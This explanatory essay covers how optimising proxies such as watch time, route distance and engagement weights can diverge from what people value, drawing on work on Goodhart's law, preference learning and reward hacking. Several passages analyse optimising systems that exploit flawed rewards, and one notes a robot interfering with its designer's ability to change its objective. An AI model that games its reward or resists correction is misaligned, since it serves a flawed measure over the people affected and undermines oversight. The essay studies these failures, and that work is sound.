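# When metrics miss what people value: the case for learning from preferences in recommender systems and autonomous systems

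## What a metric stands for, and why learning preferences was proposed

A recommender system is software that selects the few items to show a person from a very large stock of videos, posts, songs or products. An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a household robot, selects physical actions without a human operator. Engineers often build both by choosing a number and having a learning algorithm adjust the system to increase it. That number rarely covers everything the people affected care about. The specification gap is the difference between what a measured objective rewards and what those people value. Preference-based learning is a family of methods meant to narrow this gap by fitting the system's objective or behaviour to people's judgements of which outcomes are better, instead of to a formula an engineer wrote in advance.

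### Minutes watched and metres driven

According to YouTube, the site ranked videos by popularity in 2008 and showed everyone the same trending page. Personal recommendations came later, with clicks as a main signal of interest. YouTube says it discovered in 2011 that a click does not mean someone watched. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon footage, for example, might click on one video after another and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. The company added watch time as a signal in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. In 2016, Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin described the ranking objective as "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression", as quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017). An impression is one showing of a video's thumbnail to one person.

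*Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) describes how to predict expected watch time per impression with weighted logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes in which some examples count for more than others. The engineers have a log of past impressions, most of them unclicked, that records how long the viewer watched after each click. A clicked impression counts once for every second watched, and an unclicked one counts once. As long as clicks are rare, the odds of a click in this weighted data are close to the expected seconds watched per impression. Suppose a certain kind of video had 1,000 impressions, 50 clicks and 6,000 seconds of watch time. The odds are 6,000 to 950, or about 6.3, and the true average is 6 seconds.

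Watch time measures how long people watch, but not whether they are glad they did. YouTube's own example is a person who stays up late watching random videos when they could have been learning a language. In an interview that PPC Land reported in September 2026, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, described a viewer who sits through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. Both viewers add to watch time. Beaupré also said that no single metric is a good indicator of value, and that the current system weighs several signals differently depending on the person, moment and device. A feed that ranks on watch time alone is therefore a simplification of what YouTube runs today, but it makes it easy to see what the metric leaves out.

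*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with a two-seat electric vehicle that had one forward-facing camera. The researchers began in a simulator that generated random country roads. The simulated car earned reward equal to the distance it covered before it left the lane, and was then put back in the centre for another try. It could follow the lane within ten tries. On a 250-metre stretch of real road, the reward was the distance covered before the safety driver took over. The researchers chose distance over the usual penalty for drifting from the middle of the lane because they thought a system trained on that penalty could only be as good as the human intuition behind the formula.

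Distance does not capture where the passenger wanted to go, how the ride felt or how close the car came to a cyclist. Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that using this metric may lead the car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as a right turn in the UK.

Newer rewards are fuller. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, train a simulated city driver mainly on how much of a set route it completes. The reward at time step *t* is

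*r*ₜ = RCₜ × (product of the penalty factors *p*ₜ) − *T*

RCₜ is the percentage of the route covered in that step. Each *p*ₜ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the reward while the car commits a less serious infraction, such as speeding. *T* is a final deduction of 1 for a collision or for running a red light, either of which also ends the drive. The formula accounts for the destination and much of the traffic code. Jaeger and colleagues present it as a simple reward, and it is simple by the standards of the field, but someone still had to think of each infraction it penalizes.

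### The vocabulary, and a saying about targets

Minutes watched and metres driven are objectives, the quantities the algorithms increase. They are also proxies, measurable quantities that engineers optimise in place of something harder to measure, in this case a worthwhile evening or a good drive. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its action in each situation. Kendall and colleagues' policy uses a camera image, the speed and the steering angle to choose a new steering angle and a target speed. A feed's policy orders videos based on the viewer's history, the device and the time of day.

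A trajectory is one sequence of situations and actions, such as a single drive. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out how the remaining terms fit together. A reward function *R* assigns a number to each step of a trajectory τ. The sum is the return, *G*(τ), and the score of a policy π is the average return over the trajectories it produces:

*G*(τ) = *R*(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + *R*(*s*₂, *a*₂, *s*₃) + …

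*J*(π) = E[*G*(τ)]

Here *s* stands for a situation, *a* for an action and E for the average. Engineers often discount future rewards; Kendall and colleagues multiply them by 0.9 for each further step. The algorithm is guided only by *J*. If two designers write reward functions that rank drives differently, the same algorithm will generally produce cars that drive differently, and a better algorithm will not fix the worse reward function.

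The important difference between feeds and this scheme is that feeds generally don't assign a value to a whole evening of viewing. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop, almost all working recommender systems score items one by one and show those with the highest scores. A viewer may watch ten videos that each deserved their score and still wish they had slept instead.

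Feeds mostly predict engagement, which is the behaviour a platform records, such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. An engagement score therefore rests on revealed preference, which is what an observer infers a person wants from what they do. Stated preference is what the person says they want, for example in a survey. The two differ often enough to cause trouble. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which many people report watching more television than they endorse afterwards. YouTube now uses both kinds of evidence. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Beaupré writes in Search Engine Journal that the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do.

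Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in a 1975 article on monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording and notes that people now apply the law much more widely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that normally uses more bleach when it does more cleaning. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The law is a saying, and it can't be used to predict how much pressure a given measure will withstand or how bad the results will be after the measure fails.

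### The argument for learning from judgements

The case for preference-based learning is that nobody can write down the full objective, but people can tell better outcomes from worse ones when they see them. Designers can therefore collect those judgements, fit a model that predicts them, and have the algorithm raise the model's score instead of a hand-written metric.

Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest, so the algorithm will sacrifice any of it for a tiny gain in the task. They imagine a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage walls, electrical sockets and many other things, and it may not be feasible to list them all. Driving has the same problem. Knox and colleagues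 list progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car, and point out that the right weights differ between regions and between the parties concerned. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) catalogues penalties that researchers have added to their simulators over the years, each of which, like the vase penalty, covers one specific problem, such as coming too close to a pedestrian, steering jerkily or overlapping the pavement.

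*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is built on the idea that people can recognise what they cannot specify. Its examples are scrambling an egg and cleaning a table, since it is unclear how anyone would write either task as a function of a robot's sensor readings. Demonstrating the task does not always work either, because a person may be unable to show a machine with many joints and a very non-human body how to move. It is much easier to watch the attempts and say which was better. Knox and colleagues agree, but with a qualification. They say that people find it hard to score drives consistently, while judging one drive better than another is "sometimes easy".

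The remaining step is needed because a learning algorithm may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to judge in full. Amodei and colleagues had illustrated this problem with the cleaning robot. Ideally, its objective would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but it is more practical to check whether any dirt is visible. They suggested training a model on a few careful judgements to stand in for the rest. A model trained on human judgements to predict how good people would find a behaviour or an item is called a reward model. Christiano and colleagues trained one on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. People gave feedback on less than one per cent of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

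Stray and colleagues apply the argument to recommenders, using the history of clickbait. Platforms that ranked by clicks got misleading headlines. Designers turned to dwell time, how long a reader stays on a page before coming back, and later to classifiers trained on examples people had labelled as clickbait. The classifiers worked better than hand-designed metrics alone, which is some support for learning from people's judgements. But designers were fixing one problem at a time, often after it had spread, and they fixed the problems that they and their own circles happened to notice. Stray and colleagues propose that recommenders learn values directly from users and other affected people.

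Some claims in this argument are better supported than others. The point about lists is hard to dispute, although the evidence supports "nobody has managed it" rather than "cannot be written down". How well people recognise a good outcome depends on what they are shown. A clip of a second or two is enough to judge whether a robot landed its flip, but not whether a month of evenings was well spent. A reward model is also itself a proxy, and Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that a learned reward function may have absurdly high values somewhere, which a system could exploit. The case for preference learning therefore depends on whether a fitted model misses less than a written formula would in the situations that the optimised system actually reaches. This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between feeds and cars.

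### Why the gap is there in the first place

The people who chose the platform's objective may not have considered that the viewer who stays up too late might regret it. They may have considered regret but had no way to measure it for each viewing. Or they may have been able to measure it well enough, but longer sessions suited the company. The feed would look the same in all three cases, but the way to improve it would differ.

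When the designer has left something out, the remedy is to identify it and add it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward for progress that has no term for the passenger's experience, which can produce harsh acceleration and braking. Adding a comfort term addresses this. Judges who compare drives can also reveal an omission the designer never thought of, but only if they can perceive it, and a jolt is not obvious on video.

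When a quantity is hard to measure, designers need to sample it and predict the rest. YouTube knows what it would like to ask viewers, but few of them fill in surveys. It therefore trains a model on the answers it has, predicts everyone else's answers, and holds back some real responses to check the predictions. Adding more terms to the formula would not help, since the designers already know which term they want. Paying users to answer more often, as suggested at the Partnership on AI workshop, might help.

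Amodei and colleagues assume that the designer is trying to give people what they value, both when the objective is wrong and when it takes too many resources to evaluate. But an operator may have other aims. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube told video makers that it was optimising for how a video contributes to "a longer viewing session on YouTube". A longer session isn't necessarily better for the viewer. Economists study such conflicts as the principal–agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it cannot fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links that problem to the writing of reward functions. A feed adds another layer to the problem, because the operator may serve viewers badly even when the software pursues the operator's objective as intended.

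Partnership on AI observes that engagement dominates even at public-interest organisations such as the BBC, because a service that nobody uses fails under any business model. Advertising therefore explains only part of that dominance. The interests of operators and viewers also overlap a good deal. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose 0.5 per cent over two and a half months, by its own figures. Operators also sometimes override what viewers say they like, for reasons many people would accept. YouTube, for example, declines to recommend flat-earth videos even to someone who reports being very satisfied with them.

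When interests conflict, a more accurate model of what users value changes little unless the operator has a reason to act on it. Someone also has to decide whose judgements go into the model. Stray and colleagues mention driving directions that send traffic through a quiet neighbourhood. Every driver may rate the route highly, but the people who live along it aren't asked to rate it.

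## Why optimising an incomplete measure can reduce value

Watch time and route completion are useful but incomplete measures. People tend to watch more of what they like, and a car that reaches its destination has done most of what the passenger wanted. At first, raising such a measure often helps a little and leaves whatever it omits unchanged. This stops being true when the measured and unmeasured things draw on the same limited time, attention or money.

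### A week with ten free hours

Suppose a person has ten free hours a week and spends *a* of them on a video feed and *b* on everything else. The feed records only *a*. Suppose also that the value of the week is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before.

| Hours on the feed (*a*) | Other hours (*b*) | Value of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
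| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Between 2 and 5 hours, watch time and value rise together, so an engineer who compared them in this range would conclude that watch time is a good measure. Beyond 5 hours, each extra hour of watching adds less value than the hour it displaces. At 8 hours, watch time has quadrupled, but the week is worth the same as it was at the start. An algorithm that raises *a* will continue past both points until *a* reaches 10 hours and *b* falls to zero.

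Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and the person's utility *U* increases with each. A constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 rules out states *s* that have too much of everything at once. A robot, which can be any optimising system, receives a proxy that depends on only *J* < *L* of the attributes. It changes the world in small steps, within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as possible.

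If this process settles in one state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to increase a measured attribute. That would raise the proxy further, so the process would not have settled.

Reaching the minimum isn't always a disaster. In the ten-hour week, it costs the person about a quarter of the value they started with. The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes. Pick any level of utility, however low. The robot will eventually push the person to that level or below it if:

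- the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set, whatever level one picks. Loosely, a big enough push in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable;
- at least one unmeasured attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the compactness condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*), roughly the utility gained per unit of the shared resource. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero without ever rising as the attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to the constraint, and each unit of an attribute uses at least a fixed amount of the resource.

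The ten-hour week doesn't meet the second condition, because hours can't go below zero and spending zero hours on something lowers value by only a limited amount. With logarithms instead of square roots, value would fall without limit as *b* approached zero. The square root is probably a better model of giving up the last hour of gardening, and the logarithm of giving up the last hour of sleep. So how seriously to take the unlimited loss depends on how bad it would be to run out of whatever the measure omits.

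Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A feed optimised only for revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. Utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting point, whichever two attributes the designers measure. The loss is bounded because pushing diversity below zero would free up nothing for the measured attributes.

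### Paying teachers by test scores

Economists had analysed much the same problem thirty years earlier, for employees rather than robots. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over teachers' pay. Supporters of bonuses for test scores expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the tested skills.

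In the model, a worker divides attention between tasks, and attending to one makes it harder to attend to the others. In one application, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If a job done with neither is worthless, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed.

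This result holds only if the tasks compete for effort. If effort on one makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task increases effort on both, and the best bonus in the model is larger. The result also assumes that the builder will do a decent amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks. A learning algorithm doesn't meet this condition, because it learns nothing without a reward. For a feed, the closest equivalent to a fixed wage may be showing posts in chronological order, which gives up the benefits of personalisation.

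### Picking winners from noisy scores

A measure can also mislead when nothing is scarce. Suppose a platform scores 1,000 videos, and each score is the video's true value plus a random error. Value and error are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero. The top-scoring video usually has both a high value and a large positive error. Because value and error have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of the top score. In standard deviations of value, the top score averages about 4.6 and that video's true value about 2.3, while the most valuable of the 1,000 videos has an average value of about 3.2.

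This is disappointing but harmless. The top-scoring video is still far better than the average one, and choosing from a larger stock would find a better one. The platform should pick the top-scoring video and expect half the value its score suggests. In the ten-hour week, however, optimising harder makes the person worse off, so the platform should stop optimising further.

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "regressional Goodhart" for selection on noise, which they consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. They describe three other ways in which optimisation stops a measure from tracking a goal.

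In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches a region where the relationship between the measure and what people value no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate. The ten-hour week fits the extremal kind best, since the engineer learned the relationship from light users and it reverses for heavy ones.

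Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measures the effects of heavily optimising learned rewards, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the measure in ways that serve their own aims. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Different types of Goodhart effect often occur together. A video maker who pads a video to gain watch time exploits the platform's choice of measure (adversarial), and the padding raises watch time without adding anything for the viewer (causal).

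Noise does more damage when very large errors are fairly common. Suppose watch time tracks enjoyment well, except when an occasional viewer falls asleep and videos play all night. Most sessions in the top tenth by watch time might come from people who enjoyed themselves, but the longest few would come from people who were asleep. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often extreme gaps between measure and goal occur, known as the tail of the gap. They distinguish a weak law, under which overoptimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as the tail gets heavier, the correlation between measure and goal first falls to zero and then becomes negative.

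The errors in real metrics are rarely independent of what people value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that they are. It also defines a case with no Goodhart effect, in which the proxy stays informative however high the threshold and the goal approaches its maximum. To find out whether a given feed fits this case, its operator would have to check at the extremes, where data are scarcest.

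### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an incomplete proxy is safe to raise by any route whatsoever. Let *J*₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the proxy, and *J*₂(π) its average return under the true reward function. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

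*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. Leaving out the kitchen does no harm, because its value can never outweigh a difference in the rooms that count. The rooms don't compete as the hours in the ten-hour week do, since the robot can clean all three.

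But this safety can fail when the robot cleans each room with some probability. For example, one policy might clean the attic 60 per cent of the time and do nothing else, so both the proxy and the true reward are 0.6. Another might clean the attic half the time and always clean the kitchen, for a proxy of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but is worse for the owner.

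The main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that one can slightly change the probabilities of actions in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score.

A policy's score is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that situation, with later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore has one direction of improvement in the space of these visit counts. If a proxy's direction differs from that of the reward it stands in for, some small step raises the proxy score and lowers the true one, and an open set of policies always has room for that step. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because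 those policies also contain an open set.

Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that some useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof used without stating: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The 2026 paper also extends the impossibility result to simulators. Even with a perfect reward function, an inaccurate model of how the world responds will rank some pair of policies the wrong way round, unless it ranks them all correctly or rates them all equally. The paper finds no matching guarantee for simulators when the set of policies is finite, which matters for cars that learn in simulation.

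### How much of this is worst case

The hackability theorem is easy to overinterpret because a single misordered pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no algorithm would ever find the pair. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". One of their examples is a robot that could solve climate change but is learning to wash dishes. Solving climate change would earn little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward, so that policy makes the proxy hackable, but the robot's failure to find it is not a practical concern.

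Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the stronger result that value does fall, but their theorem requires scarcity, an omitted attribute that can fall a long way, and a robot that optimises to the end. A definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts for comparison, is closer to what most people would call a failure. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The ten-hour week would still count as a failure, with 3.16 against the reference policy's 4.24.

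For a single step of improvement, the condition is milder. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies a method in which a system imitates those of its own attempts that counted as successes. If a proxy decides what counts, the gain in a given situation compares with the gain from the true criterion as follows:

gain with proxy ÷ gain with true criterion = √(*I*proxy ÷ *I*true) × correlation

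*I* measures how strongly the choice of action affects the chance of success. The correlation is between how much better or worse than average each action is by the true criterion and by the proxy. If the correlation is 0.6 and *I* is four times as large for the proxy as for the true criterion, the step gains 1.2 times as much as it would with the true criterion. A crude proxy that responds clearly to the system's actions can work better than an accurate one that barely responds. But the formula covers only one step, and the correlation may change afterwards.

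Errors can also help over a longer run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient, a common training method that gradually makes high-scoring outputs more likely. With accurate rewards, training can stall for an arbitrarily long time around mediocre outputs. A proxy that wrongly gives those outputs a low score could prevent the stall, even though it ranks some policies incorrectly.

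The loss also depends on whether a proxy ignores an attribute or merely undervalues it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems that partly share the designer's aims and partly follow the evaluation. It proves that such a system puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities and falls short of the best possible result, but it doesn't prove that the result is worse than no optimisation. In the ten-hour week example, a system that gave *b* half its proper weight would settle at 8 hours of watching and a value of 4.24, which is about 5 per cent below the best, compared with 29 per cent below if it ignored *b* entirely.

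Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation will cover a shrinking share of what matters as AI systems gain more tools, because each pair of interacting tools adds a new quality to check. This seems too pessimistic about human judgement, since a viewer's single overall rating can respond to many qualities at once, including some that nobody thought to list. A system can still exploit measures learned from such ratings, though, because the measures' weights will be somewhat wrong.

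The most pessimistic of the recent results is about how much a designer would have to convey. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a lower bound on the information, in bits, that a proxy must carry about the true reward if a very capable system is to optimise it safely:

bits ≥ (1 ÷ *p*) × *D*(*V*† ‖ *V*₀)

*V*† is the lowest acceptable value, and *V*₀ is roughly the value that results when a capable system maximises an arbitrary reward function. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart *V*† and *V*₀ are when treated as probabilities. *p* is the chance that a capable system could bring about the outcome that is easiest to attain. With *V*† = 0.5, *V*₀ = 0.01 and *p* at one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, less than a typical photograph, but the authors expect realistic cases to need millions or billions of terabytes. How strong the result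 is therefore depends on quantities that are very hard to estimate. The result also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about others. The authors relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the requirement can stay just as large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

The same paper has a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, optimising some proxy by some limited amount will do better than the starting point, however few bits the designer can supply. In the ten-hour week, the right amount of optimisation takes the person to 5 hours. The watch-time data doesn't show where that point is, so the designer needs other evidence to know when to stop.

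### Changing the measure along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend that designers keep updating the objective, but they show that updating alone isn't enough. A robot that follows the proxy in the worst possible way could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only safe response would be to switch it off at once. They then assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices unmeasured attributes only as much as it must to raise measured ones.

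With an efficient robot, the designer can measure whichever attributes are most sensitive at the moment, let the robot make a small change and then choose again. In the ten-hour week at *a* = 2, an extra hour of watching is worth about twice as much as an extra hour of anything else, so the designer should reward watch time. At *a* = 5 the two are worth the same, and the designer should stop. If the feed overshoots to 6 hours, the designer should reward time away from it. Each round is guaranteed to increase value, provided the robot doesn't change the world too quickly between rounds and doesn't interfere with the designer's ability to change its objective.

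If the robot can also hold every unmeasured attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. With regular updates as well, this leads to the best feasible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

The updating scheme is also demanding, because the designer must know which attributes matter most at every stage despite being unable to list them all at the start. People can recognise problems they never listed, but they have to do so in time, since the guarantee covers only small changes between updates. YouTube's moves from clicks to watch time and then to survey ratings were updates of this kind, and they came years apart.

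## How engagement ranking departs from what users want

Most large feeds rank posts on a mixture of predicted behaviours rather than a single measure such as watch time. The operator chooses how much weight each behaviour gets, and so decides what counts as evidence that a person wants a post.

### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook picks posts from pages and groups that a user may not follow. The system gathers some of Facebook's public content, collects signals about the user and each post, predicts how the user will respond, and ranks the posts by those predictions. These include how long the user will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it, take a screenshot of it or click the "X" on it. To predict a like, the system uses how many posts on the same topic the user liked in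 the past 30 days, and how many by the same author in the past three months. Meta describes the top posts as the ones that will provide the most value for the user, but the predictions it lists are all about what the user will do.

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its formula. It released the code behind its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The candidates, as X describes them, are posts from accounts the user follows and posts from the rest of the platform. A neural network based on Grok, an AI model better known as a chatbot, estimates the probability that the user will engage with each post in each of several ways. The score is a weighted sum:

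score = *w*(like) × P(like) + *w*(reply) × P(reply) + *w*(share) × P(share) + …

codepointer, in *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, counts 18 probabilities and one other metric in the sum. Four of the weights are negative, so a post loses points if the user seems likely to block its author. The network scores each post without reference to the other candidates. Later steps lower the scores of repeated posts by one author and of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The feed then shows the posts in order of score.

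In August 2026, X's algorithm gave copying a link to a post a weight of about 20, a reply about 5, a repost about 1 and a like 0.5 (Hutchinson, 2026, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*). If a feed counted only likes and replies at these weights, one reply to a stranger's insult to a politician would raise that post's score about as much as ten likes would raise the score of a friend's holiday photograph.

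| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 10% | 0.5% | 0.055 | 0.075 |
| Insult | 4% | 2% | 0.040 | 0.120 |

The photograph comes first when a reply counts 1, but the order flips at a weight of 2, so the insult comes first when a reply counts 5. Both columns use the same predictions, which could be perfectly accurate, so better prediction would not settle which order is right. The operator has to decide how much a reply should count, even though some replies are thanks and others are angry corrections.

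Negative weights can matter just as much. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the December 2026 code, a user called Mick gives the weight on a predicted "not interested" response as −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. At the August weight, a 0.2 per cent chance of that response would lower the insult's score by 0.086 points and put it back below the photograph. Pressing "not interested" comes close to stating a preference, so an engagement score can include some of what users say they want.

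### Long sessions with little value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a platform that only wants to make its users happy could still make them worse off. It gives the example of a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a party guest finishes it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The paper's model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

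The user sees one item after another. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight to the next. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability *q*. Items are worth *v* on average while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards. Viewing each item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.

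A session therefore has two phases. The reflective self enjoys 1/(1 − *q*) items on average before it has had enough. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. If the user visits at all, the averages are

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value of session = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and does so only if the value isn't negative. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give:

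| *p* | *q* | Items per session | Value of session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

Across the first four rows, the platform makes its content more "moreish", Kleinberg and colleagues' term for a higher *p*, and sessions double in length but lose all their value. In the last row, the platform offers content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, and both length and value double. A platform that sees only the rise from 5 items to 10 can't tell which change caused it.

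If *p* rises any further with *q* at 0.8, the user stops visiting and the average session drops from 10 items to none, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that if a platform can vary only how moreish its content is, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user a value of exactly zero.

Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose that *q* is 0.8 and *v* rises steadily from 2 to 2.8 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. The value of a session then rises from 5 at *p* = 0 to 6 at *p* = 0.5, and falls to zero at about *p* = 0.9, where sessions are longest at 13.6 items. Much as in the ten-hour week, engagement is a good guide to value at first but a bad one past *p* = 0.5.

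The model assumes that users know roughly what a visit is worth to them. Someone who overestimates it would keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off, so the worst case may be worse than the model predicts. The model also leaves out habits that build up over months. It shows that long sessions can be worth little, but doesn't estimate how many are.

### When every choice counts the same

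A feed can lose value even if its users never act on impulse. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that repeatedly offers a user two items. The user takes whichever they like better, or neither. Popular items have the same modest appeal for everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − *p*)/*p* to a small fraction *p* of users and −1 to everyone else, so their average value across users is zero. If *p* is one in a hundred, a niche item is worth 99 to those who like it. A random term adds variation to each choice.

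Engagement is the chance that the user takes something. Besbes and colleagues prove that if *p* is small enough, a platform maximises engagement by offering two popular items every time. It never finds out who the fans are. They compare this with a policy that starts by offering one popular and one niche item. After each choice, the policy updates its estimate that the user is a fan, and it switches to two popular items if the estimate drops below *p*. The results depend on the discount factor δ, which measures how much the platform cares about later rounds. For very small *p*, and a popular item worth 1, the mixed policy changes the totals as follows:

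| δ | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

An engagement metric counts a delighted user and a mildly interested one the same. Users shown two popular items already choose one 84 per cent of the time, so matching an item to a fan can raise that person's engagement by at most 16 percentage points, though it may raise their enjoyment by nearly 100.

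The whole 53 per cent gain goes to the fans. Everyone else is slightly worse off while the platform tests them, and later gets the same popular items as before. Whether the platform should try to raise the average user's utility depends on whether one person's delight can make up for a small nuisance to ninety-nine others. Either way, a platform that looks ahead can search for niche tastes with almost no loss of engagement, and without measuring anyone's utility. Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where the platform didn't know how tastes were distributed, as long as few users liked niche items.

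### What Twitter users said about their feeds

To find out whether real feeds have these problems, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users in the United States about posts that an engagement ranking had chosen for them. The survey for their paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, ran from 11 to 27 February 2023.

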